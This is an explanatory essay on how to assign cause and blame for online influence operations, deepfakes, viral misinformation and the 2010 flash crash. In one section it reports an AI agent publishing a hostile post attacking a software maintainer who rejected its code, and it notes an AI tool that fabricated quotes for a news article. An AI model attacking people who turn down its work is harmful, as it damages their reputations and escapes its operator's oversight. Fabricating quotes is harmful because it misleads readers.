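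CyberScoop reports that OpenAI rated the two campaigns 1 and 2. OpenAI published the Category One rating for the other campaign, which criticised American tariffs, so the data-centre campaign must be in Category Two. That fits the category's definition, since the campaign's operators posted on several platforms without reaching a wider public. The posts about electricity prices seem to have appeared only on X, and on their own they would probably be in Category One.

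X's announcement of the takedown complicates the rating. The post had 3.2 million views by 1 September, according to Stan, and it included screenshots of the operation's posts. News organisations then covered the story. If coverage of an exposed operation counts as amplification by mainstream media, the campaign rose to Category Four after it had ended, although there was no sign that its cartoons had convinced anyone. Counting only coverage that passes on the operation's claims seems more sensible, but a researcher has to make that choice before using the scale.

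A high rating also does not show that an operation persuaded people. The 2016 Russian operation ran on at least two platforms and reached tens of millions of people, which puts it in Category Three or above, but Eady and colleagues found no measurable change in the attitudes of those who received its tweets.

Other critics think the scale rates some operations too low. In April 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported that it had stopped a commercial service that used Claude to run fake personas for clients. Anthropic argued that researchers needed ways to assess operations that work by building relationships and joining communities, as well as a scale that measures viral spread. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) takes up that criticism and proposes a framework that also covers people's conversations with AI systems and the information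 contained in the models.

A fake persona could spend a year in a local parents' group, answering questions about schools and making thirty friends, and then recommend a candidate. If nothing went viral, the operation would stay in Category One even if it changed ten votes, while a cartoon that a million people scrolled past might be in Category Three without changing any. The data-centre operators planned a similarly patient approach. In work reports that they asked ChatGPT to edit, they described building trustworthy personas with ordinary daily lives. They also drafted messages to a YouTuber, hoping to encourage criticism of the United States.

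The criticism is a fair point about measurement, but it doesn't show that such operations succeed. Anthropic expected them to become more common as AI made them cheaper, which is a forecast about how many people will try them.

### Effort and impact

DiResta's rule for interpreting these discoveries is that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact", meaning that how hard a party tried does not show how much it caused.

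Her main example dates from October 2022, when Twitter released the posts of six networks that had targeted the American midterm elections. The company had connected three of them to China and three to Iran. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) had received no likes, and the most successful had 31,303 engagements. A headline about 700,000 foreign tweets would have been accurate but misleading.

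Generative AI makes the rule more useful, because posts now take less effort to produce. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) of the network analysis company Graphika reviewed influence operations that had used AI tools. The tools let operators produce more material faster, but the quality was low, with stiff synthetic presenters and broken text, and few real people engaged with it. We can therefore infer even less about a campaign from its number of posts than we could when somebody had to write each one.

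Low engagement does not rule out slow or indirect effects. This is consistent with DiResta's rule that effort doesn't prove impact. How much weight that possibility deserves depends on how the effect is supposed to happen.

People may read posts without reacting and gradually absorb them. Engagement figures would miss this, and they can differ greatly from other measures. Shadow Play, a network of YouTube channels that praised China in videos with AI-generated voices, collected 120 million views, yet Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found little genuine engagement. Those views might have come from bots or from silent viewers. The data-centre accounts, however, had hardly any readers who could have been influenced this way. Eady and colleagues' study of 2016 is a better test than engagement figures because it measured what appeared in people's feeds, whether or not they reacted. It found no shift over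 about six months, though it could have missed an effect that took years or was very small.

An operation could also have an effect without any human readers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy warn that mass-produced propaganda may end up in language models' training data. If so, researchers would need to look for its effects in chatbots' answers rather than in likes.

In these cases, the best-supported indirect effect comes from the reaction to an operation. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which would have weakened their trust in elections. That effect would have come through journalists and politicians who overstated what the accounts had achieved. The operators still carry some of the blame, since they may well have wanted to be noticed, but the people who exaggerated the warnings are responsible for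 doing so. In the data-centre case, far more people saw X's announcement than saw the posts it described.

Platforms may still have good reason to remove unsuccessful networks. DiResta thinks X was right to act, because fake accounts that survive can gain credibility and become more effective later. But anyone can defend any claim about bots by appealing to an influence that nobody has measured, so those who argue that bots have hidden effects should say how the influence works and what evidence would count against it.

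### When the Russian bots seemed to vanish

A sudden loss of bots may show what they had been doing, as with Twitter's removal of accounts that spread false cancer claims. If nobody planned the loss as a test, it can serve as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that changes one thing and leaves the rest much the same. In October 2026, many people believed they were watching such an experiment.

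Between 7 and 11 October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres owned by Yandex, a Russian technology company. Less than a day after the last of these attacks, X users were saying that Russian-run accounts had gone quiet among supporters of Trump, the German party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) and the British party Reform UK. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found that six of the most widely shared posts had drawn 6.3 million views. The Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said that it had become easier to breathe on social media.

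The evidence that people cited most was a genuine chart from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for millions of websites. It showed that by 11 October, automated requests from Yandex's network had fallen to 0.4% of their recent high. But most of that traffic came from Yandex's web crawler, which visits websites to index them for the company's search engine, and the chart did not count social media accounts. Because web crawlers and automated social media accounts are both called "bots", people mistook an outage at a search engine for a propaganda network going silent. Someone put the Reform UK logo beside the chart and claimed that the party's traffic had collapsed, although the chart contains no data about the party.

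It was also doubtful that the strikes had removed the accounts. Facciani (2026) explains in *The Russian Bots Didn't Disappear. So Why Did the Internet Feel Nicer?* that Russian campaigns often run through networks outside Russia to hide where they come from.

Graphika tested the claim about the AfD. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in the AfD-related communities that it tracks published 40,365 posts. A week earlier, 1,037 accounts had published 42,040. This 4% fall was not unusual, since the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38% from one week to the next over the previous eleven weeks.

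The test is better at ruling out a collapse than at detecting a small loss. If Russian-run accounts had written 5% of those posts and then all stopped, the total would have dropped by 5%, which is also well within the normal range. Graphika's finding that the communities had kept their active accounts and heaviest posters partly makes up for this. A more direct check is to watch accounts that researchers have already tied to Russia. LetsData, a company that monitors disinformation, did this and found that the networks kept to their usual weekly rhythm (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*).

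Another chart showed activity around the AfD falling by 30% and then 56%, but named no platform or source. Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, shared it, and the French newspaper *Le Parisien* repeated his claim. Jarosław Wolski, a Polish political scientist, had shared a graphic with the same 56% figure. Facciani writes that Wolski later deleted it and apologised because it had turned out to be AI-generated. So a generative model produced the false evidence that bots had gone silent, and well-known people amplified it.

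Many users sincerely reported that their feeds had become calmer. One explanation Facciani passes on is that people posted cheerfully about the missing bots, others responded, and the recommender systems then showed everyone more cheerful posts. Threads, a social network owned by Meta, also changed its recommender system at about the same time. Either could have made feeds more pleasant even if no Russian accounts had gone offline. Nobody has measured how much each contributed.

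Even a real disappearance would have shown only how much the accounts posted. If AfD-related posts had fallen by half, the party's voters would still have held their opinions, and learning how they formed them would have required something like the 2016 survey. In *Evidence Does Not Show Decreased Russian Propaganda After Ukrainian Strikes*, Heer (2026) similarly argues that blaming foreign propaganda for online hostility draws attention away from the platforms that reward it and from local people who are hostile of their own accord.

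The strikes may still have had some effect. Graphika saw its clearest declines in Russian-speaking spaces, and Facciani suggests that internet outages inside Russia might explain the quieter Telegram channels there. Josef Holnburger of CeMAS, a German organisation that studies disinformation, also thinks the attack could have consequences, although he calls the viral graphics misleading in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?* (2026). Outsiders have so little access to replies and individual accounts that they would struggle to confirm or rule out a modest change in either.

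## Who was held responsible when people passed on a fake?

When a fake spreads through people who post under their own names, investigators can sometimes trace it from one person to the next. In Maryland in 2024, police identified both the man who made a false recording of a school principal and a teacher who sent it to a student. In England that summer, courts jailed people for urging violence after a false name spread, but the best-known early publishers of the name went unpunished. In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on a software volunteer, and it was hard to find out whether anyone had told it to.

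### A cloned voice in Pikesville

On 17 January 2024 an Instagram account that covers crime in Baltimore posted what sounded like a secret recording of Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School, insulting Black students and Jewish parents. The school system immediately removed him from the school. Strangers sent death threats, and police guarded his house.

Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director, had made the recording with a clone of Eiswert's voice after Eiswert began investigating a $1,916 payment to Darien's roommate and told Darien that the school would not renew his contract. Segelbaum and Griffin (2025), in *‘Life will never be the same’*, report the facts that a prosecutor later read out in court. Darien had bought a subscription to a voice-cloning website and uploaded audio of a private conversation with Eiswert from 2023. Someone then edited the result and added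 background noise. A person, not the software, decided what the voice would say and who would hear it.

At about ten o'clock on the night before the clip went viral, someone sent it from an unfamiliar email address to Darien himself and two teachers, according to Price (2024). One of the teachers, whom the speaker in the clip names as someone the school should never have hired, forwarded it to several news outlets, the civil rights organisation NAACP and a student. According to charging documents quoted by The Baltimore Banner, she knew the student "would rapidly spread the message". The clip was on social media about half an hour after the email.

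Much larger accounts then spread the recording. *Welcome to Fakesville* (Kushner, 2024) describes how DeRay McKesson, an activist and former pupil of Eiswert's, shared it with his 900,000 followers on X and called for the principal's dismissal. One version had nearly two million views within hours, according to the BBC's *The racist AI deepfake that fooled and divided a community*.

#### How the police found the maker

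Eiswert told detectives on the first day that he suspected Darien. Over the next two months they obtained records from Google and two phone companies. These linked the email account to Darien's phone number and to an internet address registered to his grandmother.

The technical evidence was weaker at first. Police cited Darien's searches for OpenAI tools on the school network and described the large language models behind them, but those models mainly produce text, and many school employees might have searched for the same tools. One forensic analyst found traces of AI-generated content with human editing, and another concluded that someone had spliced several recordings together. These findings showed that the clip was fake but not who had made it. Police needed nine months to get into Darien's phone, where they found a search for "AI Voice Cloning" and evidence of the website he had used.

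Police could trace the first steps through an email account, a few named employees and a teacher who admitted forwarding the file. The facts read out in court covered the clip's appearance online, the threats, the phone calls and the fear among staff, but did not divide that harm among the people who shared it. The prosecutor did not need to divide it, because Darien had started the chain and meant it to hurt Eiswert.

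#### The sentence, and the people who got none

Darien's original charges included theft, stalking and retaliating against a witness. In April 2025 he entered an Alford plea to a single misdemeanour, disturbing school operations, so he accepted that prosecutors could prove the case but did not admit guilt. The judge sentenced him to four months in jail, out of a maximum of six. The county's chief prosecutor said the law needed to catch up with the technology.

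Darien is now serving a far longer sentence for other crimes. A federal judge gave him 20 years for sexually exploiting eight boys, according to WCBM's *Former Baltimore County athletic director sentenced for child exploitation crimes* (2026). Newsday reports that investigators found evidence of those crimes while searching his phone and other devices, so the recording led to the longer sentence but was not the reason for it. Readers of both stories could easily conclude, wrongly, that an American court had imposed 20 years for a deepfake.

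Police did not charge the teacher. Her own statement showed that she had forwarded the clip and expected it to spread, but not that she knew it was fake. It is also uncertain how much she contributed to its spread. According to police, the clip reached the public through her student, but Darien had also sent it to another teacher and could have posted it himself. Without her, it might have come out a day later or through someone else.

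The people who gave the clip most of its audience were even further from facing a criminal charge. After the police announced the charges, McKesson admitted that he had been fooled, Arab News reported. Alfie Malone, a Baltimore postman and podcaster, told the BBC that he had compared the clip with genuine recordings of Eiswert before resharing it. They sounded the same, as expected from a clone of Eiswert's real voice. Malone took more care than most people do, and it's hard to blame him when the software had made his check almost useless.

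Carelessness is usually a matter for the civil courts. Eiswert sued Darien, the school system, three of its staff and the two teachers, alleging that the teachers had made no effort to check the recording. According to Law&Crime's *'Refused to correct the record'*, his complaint also described politicians and activists spreading the clip, but The Baltimore Banner lists none of them as defendants. One likely reason is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating the user of an online service as the publisher of something another person provided. In 2006 the California Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had reposted someone else's article. Section 230 would probably protect McKesson, and the teachers might also try to rely on it.

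Much of the complaint concerned the school system, which Eiswert accused of hiring Darien without proper checks. The complaint alleged that his union gave officials an expert analysis within 48 hours concluding that the audio was not genuine, but that they refused to correct the record. Eiswert's lawyers also argued that the superintendent's public condemnation of the comments implied that he had made them. If so, she amplified the fake with more authority than any Instagram account. No court ruled on these claims, because the parties settled on undisclosed terms. Kathryn Albert, the assistant principal whom listeners took to be the "Kathy" addressed in the clip, made similar accusations in a June 2026 suit, according to The Baltimore Banner. She too is suing the two teachers.

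Maryland's legislature rejected a bill against AI impersonation in 2025 and passed another in 2026. The Baltimore Banner reports that using someone's voice print to cause harm can now bring five years in prison if there is one victim and ten if there are more. The purpose clause of the Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Law* act refers to people who act "in order to cause certain harm", which would fit Darien but hardly someone who forwarded the clip believing it was real.

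The man punished in Pikesville had acted with intent, and his guilt was also the easiest to prove. How much each person contributed to the harm mattered less. The people whose accounts turned a school scandal into a national one faced no penalty, which is mostly defensible if blame requires knowing what one is doing.

### A false name after the Southport murders

On 29 July 2024 a seventeen-year-old stabbed three girls to death at a Taylor Swift-themed dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Within hours, people online were saying that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker called "Ali Al-Shakati", according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025). The attacker was born in Cardiff and had a different name. Police announced the next day that the name was wrong, but could not give the right one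 because the law protects the identity of suspects under 18. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee concluded that the shortage of official information had "created a vacuum" in which misinformation grew.

One of the first widely seen posts with the false name came from a woman in Cheshire, who added that if it was true, "all hell is about to break loose". She later said she had copied it from elsewhere. Channel3Now, a website that published crime stories from several countries, then reported the name as fact. Some commentators blamed Russia, but BBC reporters who traced the people behind the site found a commercial operation with contributors in Pakistan and the United States. The site apologised. Police in Lahore arrested a web developer connected to the site and accused him of cyberterrorism. A court released him within weeks, after investigators found no evidence that he had invented the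 story.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that gave evidence to the committee, counted more than 30,000 mentions of the name from over 18,000 accounts on X by the following afternoon. It also found that X had listed the name among its trending topics and that TikTok had suggested it as a search.

#### What the recommender systems did

Those suggestions show that platform software put the false name in front of people who had not looked for it. Nobody seems to have established how many of them came to believe it or joined a riot because of it. The committee stated in its summary that recommendation algorithms had amplified misleading and hateful messages. It was less certain in its introduction, where it described calls to violence as amplified "in some cases seemingly", and it recommended more research into how far these algorithms spread harm.

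Ofcom, the communications regulator, was also fairly cautious. The SCL's *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee launches inquiry into social media* reports Ofcom's view that the riots demonstrated the role algorithmic recommendations can play in driving divisive narratives, and that the companies' responses had been "uneven". That is a conclusion about what such systems can do. To go further, Ofcom would have needed the platforms' records of how many views came from recommendations, followers and searches, and a way to estimate what people would otherwise have seen.

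Rioting began in Southport on the evening of 30 July, when a crowd attacked a mosque, and it spread to other towns over the following week. The committee blamed online messages for it only "in part". The false name may not have been a but-for cause, because rumours that the killer was a migrant were circulating before the name appeared, and the first crowd might have gathered without it. A judge allowed the press to identify the real attacker on 1 August, and some of the worst violence, including an attempt to burn a hotel that housed asylum seekers in Rotherham, came three days later. People who were still rioting by then either hadn't heard the correction or didn't care about it. The name may have made the first riot larger or earlier, but no evidence shows by how much.

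#### Why courts jailed some posters and not others

The Online Safety Act's criminal offence of sending a false communication took effect in English law in January 2024. The sender must know that the information is false and intend it to cause real psychological or physical harm to those likely to see it. A person who repeats a rumour in good faith, or without caring much whether it is true, doesn't commit the offence. Police arrested the woman in Cheshire on suspicion of this offence and of stirring up racial hatred, but later dropped the case for lack of evidence. By contrast, a court jailed a man in Derby for three months over a TikTok livestream in which he pretended to be running from rioters, since he must have known that no one was chasing him.

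The longer sentences came under an older law against publishing material intended to stir up racial hatred, where it makes no difference whether the material is true. Three of the cases appear in the sources for the committee's timeline:

| Poster | What the post urged | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Lucy Connolly | Mass deportation, and setting fire to hotels housing asylum seekers | 31 months |
| Tyler Kay | The same, in words largely copied from Connolly | 38 months |
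| Jordan Parlour | An attack on a hotel in Leeds that housed asylum seekers | 20 months |

Prosecutors did not have to show that any of these posts had led to an attack, because publishing them with the necessary intent was the crime. The courts therefore avoided the questions about causation that had troubled the committee, and the sentences are little evidence of how much each post contributed to the violence. Connolly's post had about 310,000 views before she deleted it. Parlour's first post received six likes, although the judge noted that it also went to his 1,500 Facebook friends. Kay copied Connolly's post and received a longer sentence than she did, but he had also shared a message that encouraged action against an immigration law firm.

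All three had posted under accounts that police could easily connect to them, and all three pleaded guilty. The cases were therefore easy to prove, which helps to explain why Kay and Parlour went to prison less than two weeks after the attack. Intent also mattered a great deal, since the courts were punishing people for urging others to burn or smash buildings with people inside, which most of us would think worse than repeating a wrong name. But a reader who counted the prison sentences to find out who had caused the riots would give too much weight to a few angry individuals and almost none to the website, the people who first spread the rumour and the companies whose software suggested the name to users.

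The committee proposed to correct part of this imbalance. It held that users should be liable for what they post and that platforms are responsible too, especially for the systems they use to circulate or amplify content. Many of the Online Safety Act's provisions were not yet in force during the riots, but the committee found little evidence that they would have made a difference. It asked for platforms to demote misinformation that fact-checkers have identified, and to assess and report the risks of content that is legal but harmful. Ministers have not fully accepted its case. MPs renewed their calls for reform in May 2026 and the government resisted, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026).

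### An AI agent and a software volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make the library faster. Willison (2026) judged that the proposal was clearly AI-generated and that the account was running on OpenClaw, software for operating AI agents. Shambaugh closed the proposal because, according to PC Gamer, the matplotlib team had reserved the task for human contributors.

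The account replied with a link to a blog post, under the name MJ Rathbun, that accused Shambaugh of prejudice and "gatekeeping". He called it a hit piece intended to damage his reputation. PC Gamer reported that the bot had "retaliated", which implies that the software had a motive. The public record shows only that a hostile post followed a rejection. A model trained on human writing could produce an aggrieved post because people often write them after a rejection, whatever was or was not going on inside it.

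#### What "unprompted" could mean

Willison took the exchange as a sign that the agent was fairly autonomous. 404 Media was more doubtful and called MJ Rathbun an "alleged" AI agent. It pointed to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where much of the activity had come from people pretending to be interesting agents.

The operator may have influenced the attack without writing it. They might have read Shambaugh's refusal and asked for an attack on him. Or they might have written general instructions weeks earlier, such as to blog about every contribution and defend it firmly, and not looked again. They might also have given the agent only a broad goal and permission to publish. In each case the operator started the software and let it post in public, so they were a but-for cause of the attack, though blame varies much more. Asking for the attack would be a deliberate wrong, while leaving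 an agent unsupervised with a blog and combative instructions looks more like carelessness. How serious that carelessness is depends on whether the operator could have foreseen a personal attack.

GitHub's public log and the blog show what the account published and in what order, but not what its operator had told it to do. The agent's instruction files and record of prompts would be useful evidence of that, but the operator controls them. An operator's own statement would also help, but anyone who ordered the attack would benefit from claiming that the agent came up with it on its own.

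#### Errors that the coverage added

Most readers found the agent's post through people who criticised it, including Shambaugh, so they usually saw the accusation alongside a rebuttal. This was nearly the opposite of what happened in Pikesville. In a passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026), Shambaugh expected a person who searched for his name to be confused, but to ask him or look at the GitHub discussion. He was more worried about other AI agents, and less sure what they would make of the post.

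The technology site Ars Technica then published an article containing quotes that Shambaugh had never written. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guessed that the article's authors had asked ChatGPT or a similar tool to collect quotes from his blog, which blocks AI agents, and that the tool had made up plausible ones when it could not open the page. In one invented quote, he supposedly warned that inaccurate material "can become part of a persistent public record". Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotes and withdrew the article.

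His explanation of how it happened remains a guess, but the journalists were clearly responsible for printing the quotes, whatever the tool produced. They could have checked them by opening his blog or emailing him. Responsibility for the agent's original post is harder to assign because it depends on instructions that only the operator could have known.

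## What caused the flash crash of 6 May 2010?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Investigators had much better evidence than anyone has about the agent that attacked Shambaugh, because the exchange had logged every order and regulators knew the main selling program's instructions. Officials still gave two different accounts. In 2010 they emphasised a mutual fund company's decision to sell through a very simple algorithm. In 2015 they accused a man trading from his home in London of contributing to the crash.

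### Futures, order books and fast traders

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something later at a price set now. The crash centred on the E-mini S&P 500, a future that pays out in cash according to an index of 500 large American companies. One contract was worth about $55,000 that afternoon, and its price moves in steps, called ticks, worth $12.50 each. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) matches buyers with sellers through an order book, a list of unaccepted offers to buy and sell. Traders can see how many contracts are on offer at the ten best prices on each side, but not who placed the orders. Suppose buyers want 300 contracts at 1,150.00 and 500 more at 1,149.75. Someone who sells 400 at once fills all the orders at the first price and moves the price down one tick. If buyers wanted only 100 contracts at each price, the same sale would fill all the orders at four prices.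 Traders call a market liquid when they can trade a lot quickly without moving the price much. High-frequency traders are firms whose software buys and sells very rapidly, usually for tiny gains, and rarely holds many contracts for long.

### From 2:32 to 3:00 p.m.

The day had started badly because of the Greek debt crisis. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones share index was down about 2.5%, and the buy orders in the E-mini book had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. The sequence below comes from the joint findings of the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published on 30 September 2010. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary. All times are in New York time.

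| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32–2:41 | High-frequency traders, longer-term investors and others buy what the program sells |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they have built up, and the E-mini falls about 3% in four minutes |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but end up with only about 200 more, and the price falls another 1.7% |
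| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remain, and the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to rise |
| 2:51 | The selling program finishes |
| 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The pause was automatic. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the exchange's software stops trading when waiting orders would push the price beyond a set range, which was six index points for the E-mini. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. An auction then set a new starting price.

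The worst disruption in individual shares came after the E-mini had begun to recover. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, and their staff then had to decide whether to resume trading. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about, and others worried that exchanges would later cancel their trades. Many firms offered to trade less or withdrew entirely, and these withdrawals were the main way people amplified this part of the crash. Orders to sell at any price then traded against placeholder bids as low as one cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at least 60% away from the 2:40 price, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

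### A choice about human judgement

The staff did not name the fund company, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed. Its algorithm sold contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

The regulators' staff stressed that a customer with a large order must "make a choice as to how much human judgment is involved", a point missing from the headline about regulators blaming an algorithm. The customer can give the order to a broker, enter the orders manually, or use an algorithm that considers price, time or volume. Waddell & Reed had chosen differently for a sale at least as large within the previous year. It used manual orders together with algorithms that considered price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

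The earlier sale shows that the fund could have sold the same number of contracts over an afternoon instead of 20 minutes, for the same purpose of protecting its shares against a falling market. This gives the staff's explanation a reasonable counterfactual, though nobody can observe what would have happened.

It is less clear how much blame that deserves. The company said it had not intended to disrupt the market, and Nautilus calls the order "basically unremarkable" because the firm had been making similar trades for decades. But the regulators found that the sale produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year, and that only two sales in the previous twelve months had been as large. Whoever started the program could also see that the market was already under stress. Still, a careful person with this information might have expected a poor price but not a crash.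 Bart Chilton, one of the CFTC's commissioners, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit".

### How resold contracts sped up the program

The program's designers used trading volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb, which works if high volume means that many people want to buy. On 6 May, much of the volume came from high-frequency traders who bought contracts and resold them within moments, which the staff compared to a game of hot potato. The same few thousand contracts could generate a great deal of volume without reaching anyone who wanted to keep them, and the program sold more as volume rose.

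A simplified calculation shows how strong this feedback could become. Let V be the number of contracts that other people trade each minute for their own reasons, x the number the program sells, and m the number of times each of those x contracts changes hands, including the program's own sale. Total volume is V + mx, so the program's selling settles at x = 0.09(V + mx), or

x = 0.09V / (1 − 0.09m).

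If V is 10,000 and nobody resells the program's contracts, m is 1 and the program sells about 990 contracts a minute. The program sells about 1,640 a minute if each contract changes hands five times, and 9,000 if each changes hands ten times. At twelve times there is no stable rate, and the program would sell faster every minute until it finished the order. These numbers are invented, but they show how heavily the effect of a cautious-looking rule depends on how other traders behave.

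The CME objected to the staff's emphasis on the sale. In a reply quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), it pointed out that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume of 5.7 million, and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. The second figure is weak evidence, because a program that aims for 9% of volume will end up near 9% whether or not the market can absorb its sales. Total volume is also a poor comparison for the first figure, because it includes trading by intermediaries. The staff instead counted trades by investors who intended to hold their new positions. Between 2:32 and 2:45, these investors sold more than 80,000 contracts, about 35,000 of them through the program, and bought only about 50,000. Without the program, they would have sold about 45,000, less than they bought. This calculation is too simple, since some of the buyers came in only because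 the price had dropped, but the sale was still large compared with demand from these investors.

The program's selling speed also complicates the staff's explanation. When trading resumed, it had about 40,000 contracts left and sold them in under six minutes, at roughly 7,000 a minute, compared with an average of about 2,700 before the pause. It sold fastest while the price was rising. Heavy selling therefore did not have to push the price down, and the lack of buyers just before 2:45 was at least as important as the selling.

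### Did high-frequency traders cause it?

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, studied every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, using records that identified the account on each side. One early version of the paper sorted more than 15,000 accounts into six groups, including high-frequency traders, other intermediaries, and investors who were mainly buying or selling. Their first analysis also supplied part of the regulators' explanation of the crash, so the paper and that explanation are not independent.

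In their 2014 version, the researchers concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash "but contributed to it". They described how these firms sell to the last few buyers at the best price in the order book, after which the price drops a tick and slower traders have to accept the new price. This costs the slower traders a little on a calm day and has no lasting effect on the price, but it can speed up the fall when nearly everyone is selling. High-frequency traders were much more likely than traditional market makers to take the last 100 contracts before a price change.

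The version published in 2017 has a narrower conclusion. It reports that high-frequency traders adjusted their holdings to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the previous three days, whereas market makers changed their behaviour. It also shows that intermediaries could absorb little of the 75,000-contract sale, since their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts over the four days.

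High-frequency traders could have affected the crash even if their behavior did not change, just as a driver who always goes the same speed may cause no accidents on a dry road and several on ice. When Kirilenko and colleagues write that these traders "did not cause" the crash, they seem to mean that the traders did not start it. The but-for test gives no clear answer, because the result depends on what replaces the traders. If they had bought and held, there would have been less reselling and the selling program would have slowed down. If they had been absent, the program would have lost some of its first buyers.

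### What the fund's own trades showed

Most researchers had to infer what Waddell & Reed's program did from market data, but Menkveld and Yueshen obtained records of the fund's trades for their paper, also called *The Flash Crash*. The records helped with a disagreement about how the program sold. Nanex, a market data company, had argued that it only placed offers and waited for buyers, which would make it a less likely cause of a sudden fall. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half its orders were of that kind, and the other half were orders to sell immediately at the best available price.

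Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on the link between markets. Traders normally keep the E-mini in line with SPY, a fund that tracks the same index and trades on stock exchanges. If the E-mini gets cheap relative to SPY, they buy the E-mini and sell SPY, which passes some of the selling on to a much larger pool of investors. Menkveld and Yueshen found signs that this link broke down, which would have left the fund selling E-minis relying on buyers in that market alone. According to a summary in INSEAD Knowledge, prices on different exchanges stopped matching just before the crash, and the shares affected first were also the first to crash.

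They call the evidence suggestive, which seems right. The broken link may have made the crash worse, but a wave of selling could also have both broken the link and pushed down prices, and the order of events would be the same.

### How far should the price have fallen?

Price impact is the price change that an order causes, as distinct from the change that would have happened anyway. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, estimated how much impact a sale of this size would usually have. (Kyle also worked on the study of high-frequency traders.)

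A common rule of thumb is that selling 1% of a company's shares lowers the price by about 1%. By that rule, the fund's sale should have moved the market by 0.03%. Kyle and Obizhaeva argue that the rule fails for very active markets. They measure time by how often large investment decisions reach a market. By that measure, time passes about 225 times faster in the whole stock market than in a typical company's shares. Selling 5% of one day's volume of index futures is therefore like selling 5% of a typical company's trading volume every day for 225 days. They estimated the remaining numbers in their formula from about 400,000 large orders in American shares between 2001 and 2005, then applied the formula to five crashes.

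| Event | Actual fall | Fall predicted by their formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 crash | 25% | 46.43% |
| 1987 crash | 32% | 16.77% |
| George Soros's sales, 1987 | 22% | 6.27% |
| Société Générale's sales, 2008 | 9.44% | 10.79% |
| Flash crash, 2010 | 5.12% | 0.61% |

The formula does far better than the rule of thumb, but its largest proportional error is for the flash crash, when the E-mini fell more than eight times as far as predicted. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that the speed of the sale, which their formula does not include, may have added a large temporary effect. The 1987 Soros sales were also very fast and show a similar gap, and prices recovered within minutes in both cases.

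This supports the regulators' emphasis on the choice of algorithm, since a slower sale should have had an effect closer to 0.61%. But the formula also ignores how fragile a market is, and the buy side of the order book had already lost more than half its orders before the sale began. The gap between 0.61% and 5.12% combines the effects of speed, a weak market, everyone else's selling, and any error in a formula built from single shares, so it doesn't measure any of them separately.

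### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015 the American authorities announced charges against Navinder Singh Sarao, who had traded E-minis through his own one-man company. *Criminal Complaint* (LaBerta, 2015), an FBI agent's sworn statement, accused him of fraud, market manipulation and spoofing. The CFTC also brought a civil case. American law defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before anyone accepts. In one form of spoofing, called layering, a trader places several false orders at different prices to make it look as if many people want to sell. Other traders, and the programs that watch the order book for them, may then lower their own prices. The spoofer sells before the drop, buys back more cheaply and cancels the false orders.

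Sarao paid programmers to adapt commercial trading software for this. His program typically placed four to six very large sell orders three or more ticks above the best offer, where buyers were unlikely to reach them, and moved them whenever the price moved. The layered orders averaged 504 contracts on the days the CFTC examined most closely, while other traders' orders averaged 7. In an email to a programmer, he wrote that he wanted to "spoof" the market down.

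On 6 May Sarao ran the program without a break from 12:17 until 2:40 p.m. According to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015), the program placed five and later six orders, totalling 3,600 contracts by the end, and replaced or modified them more than 19,000 times. These orders made up 20% to 29% of the visible sell orders, and by 2:40 they almost equalled the entire buy side of the order book. Sarao also placed 135 sell orders of 188 or 289 contracts between 1:33 and 2:45, and cancelled 132 of them before they traded. He made about $879,000 that day.

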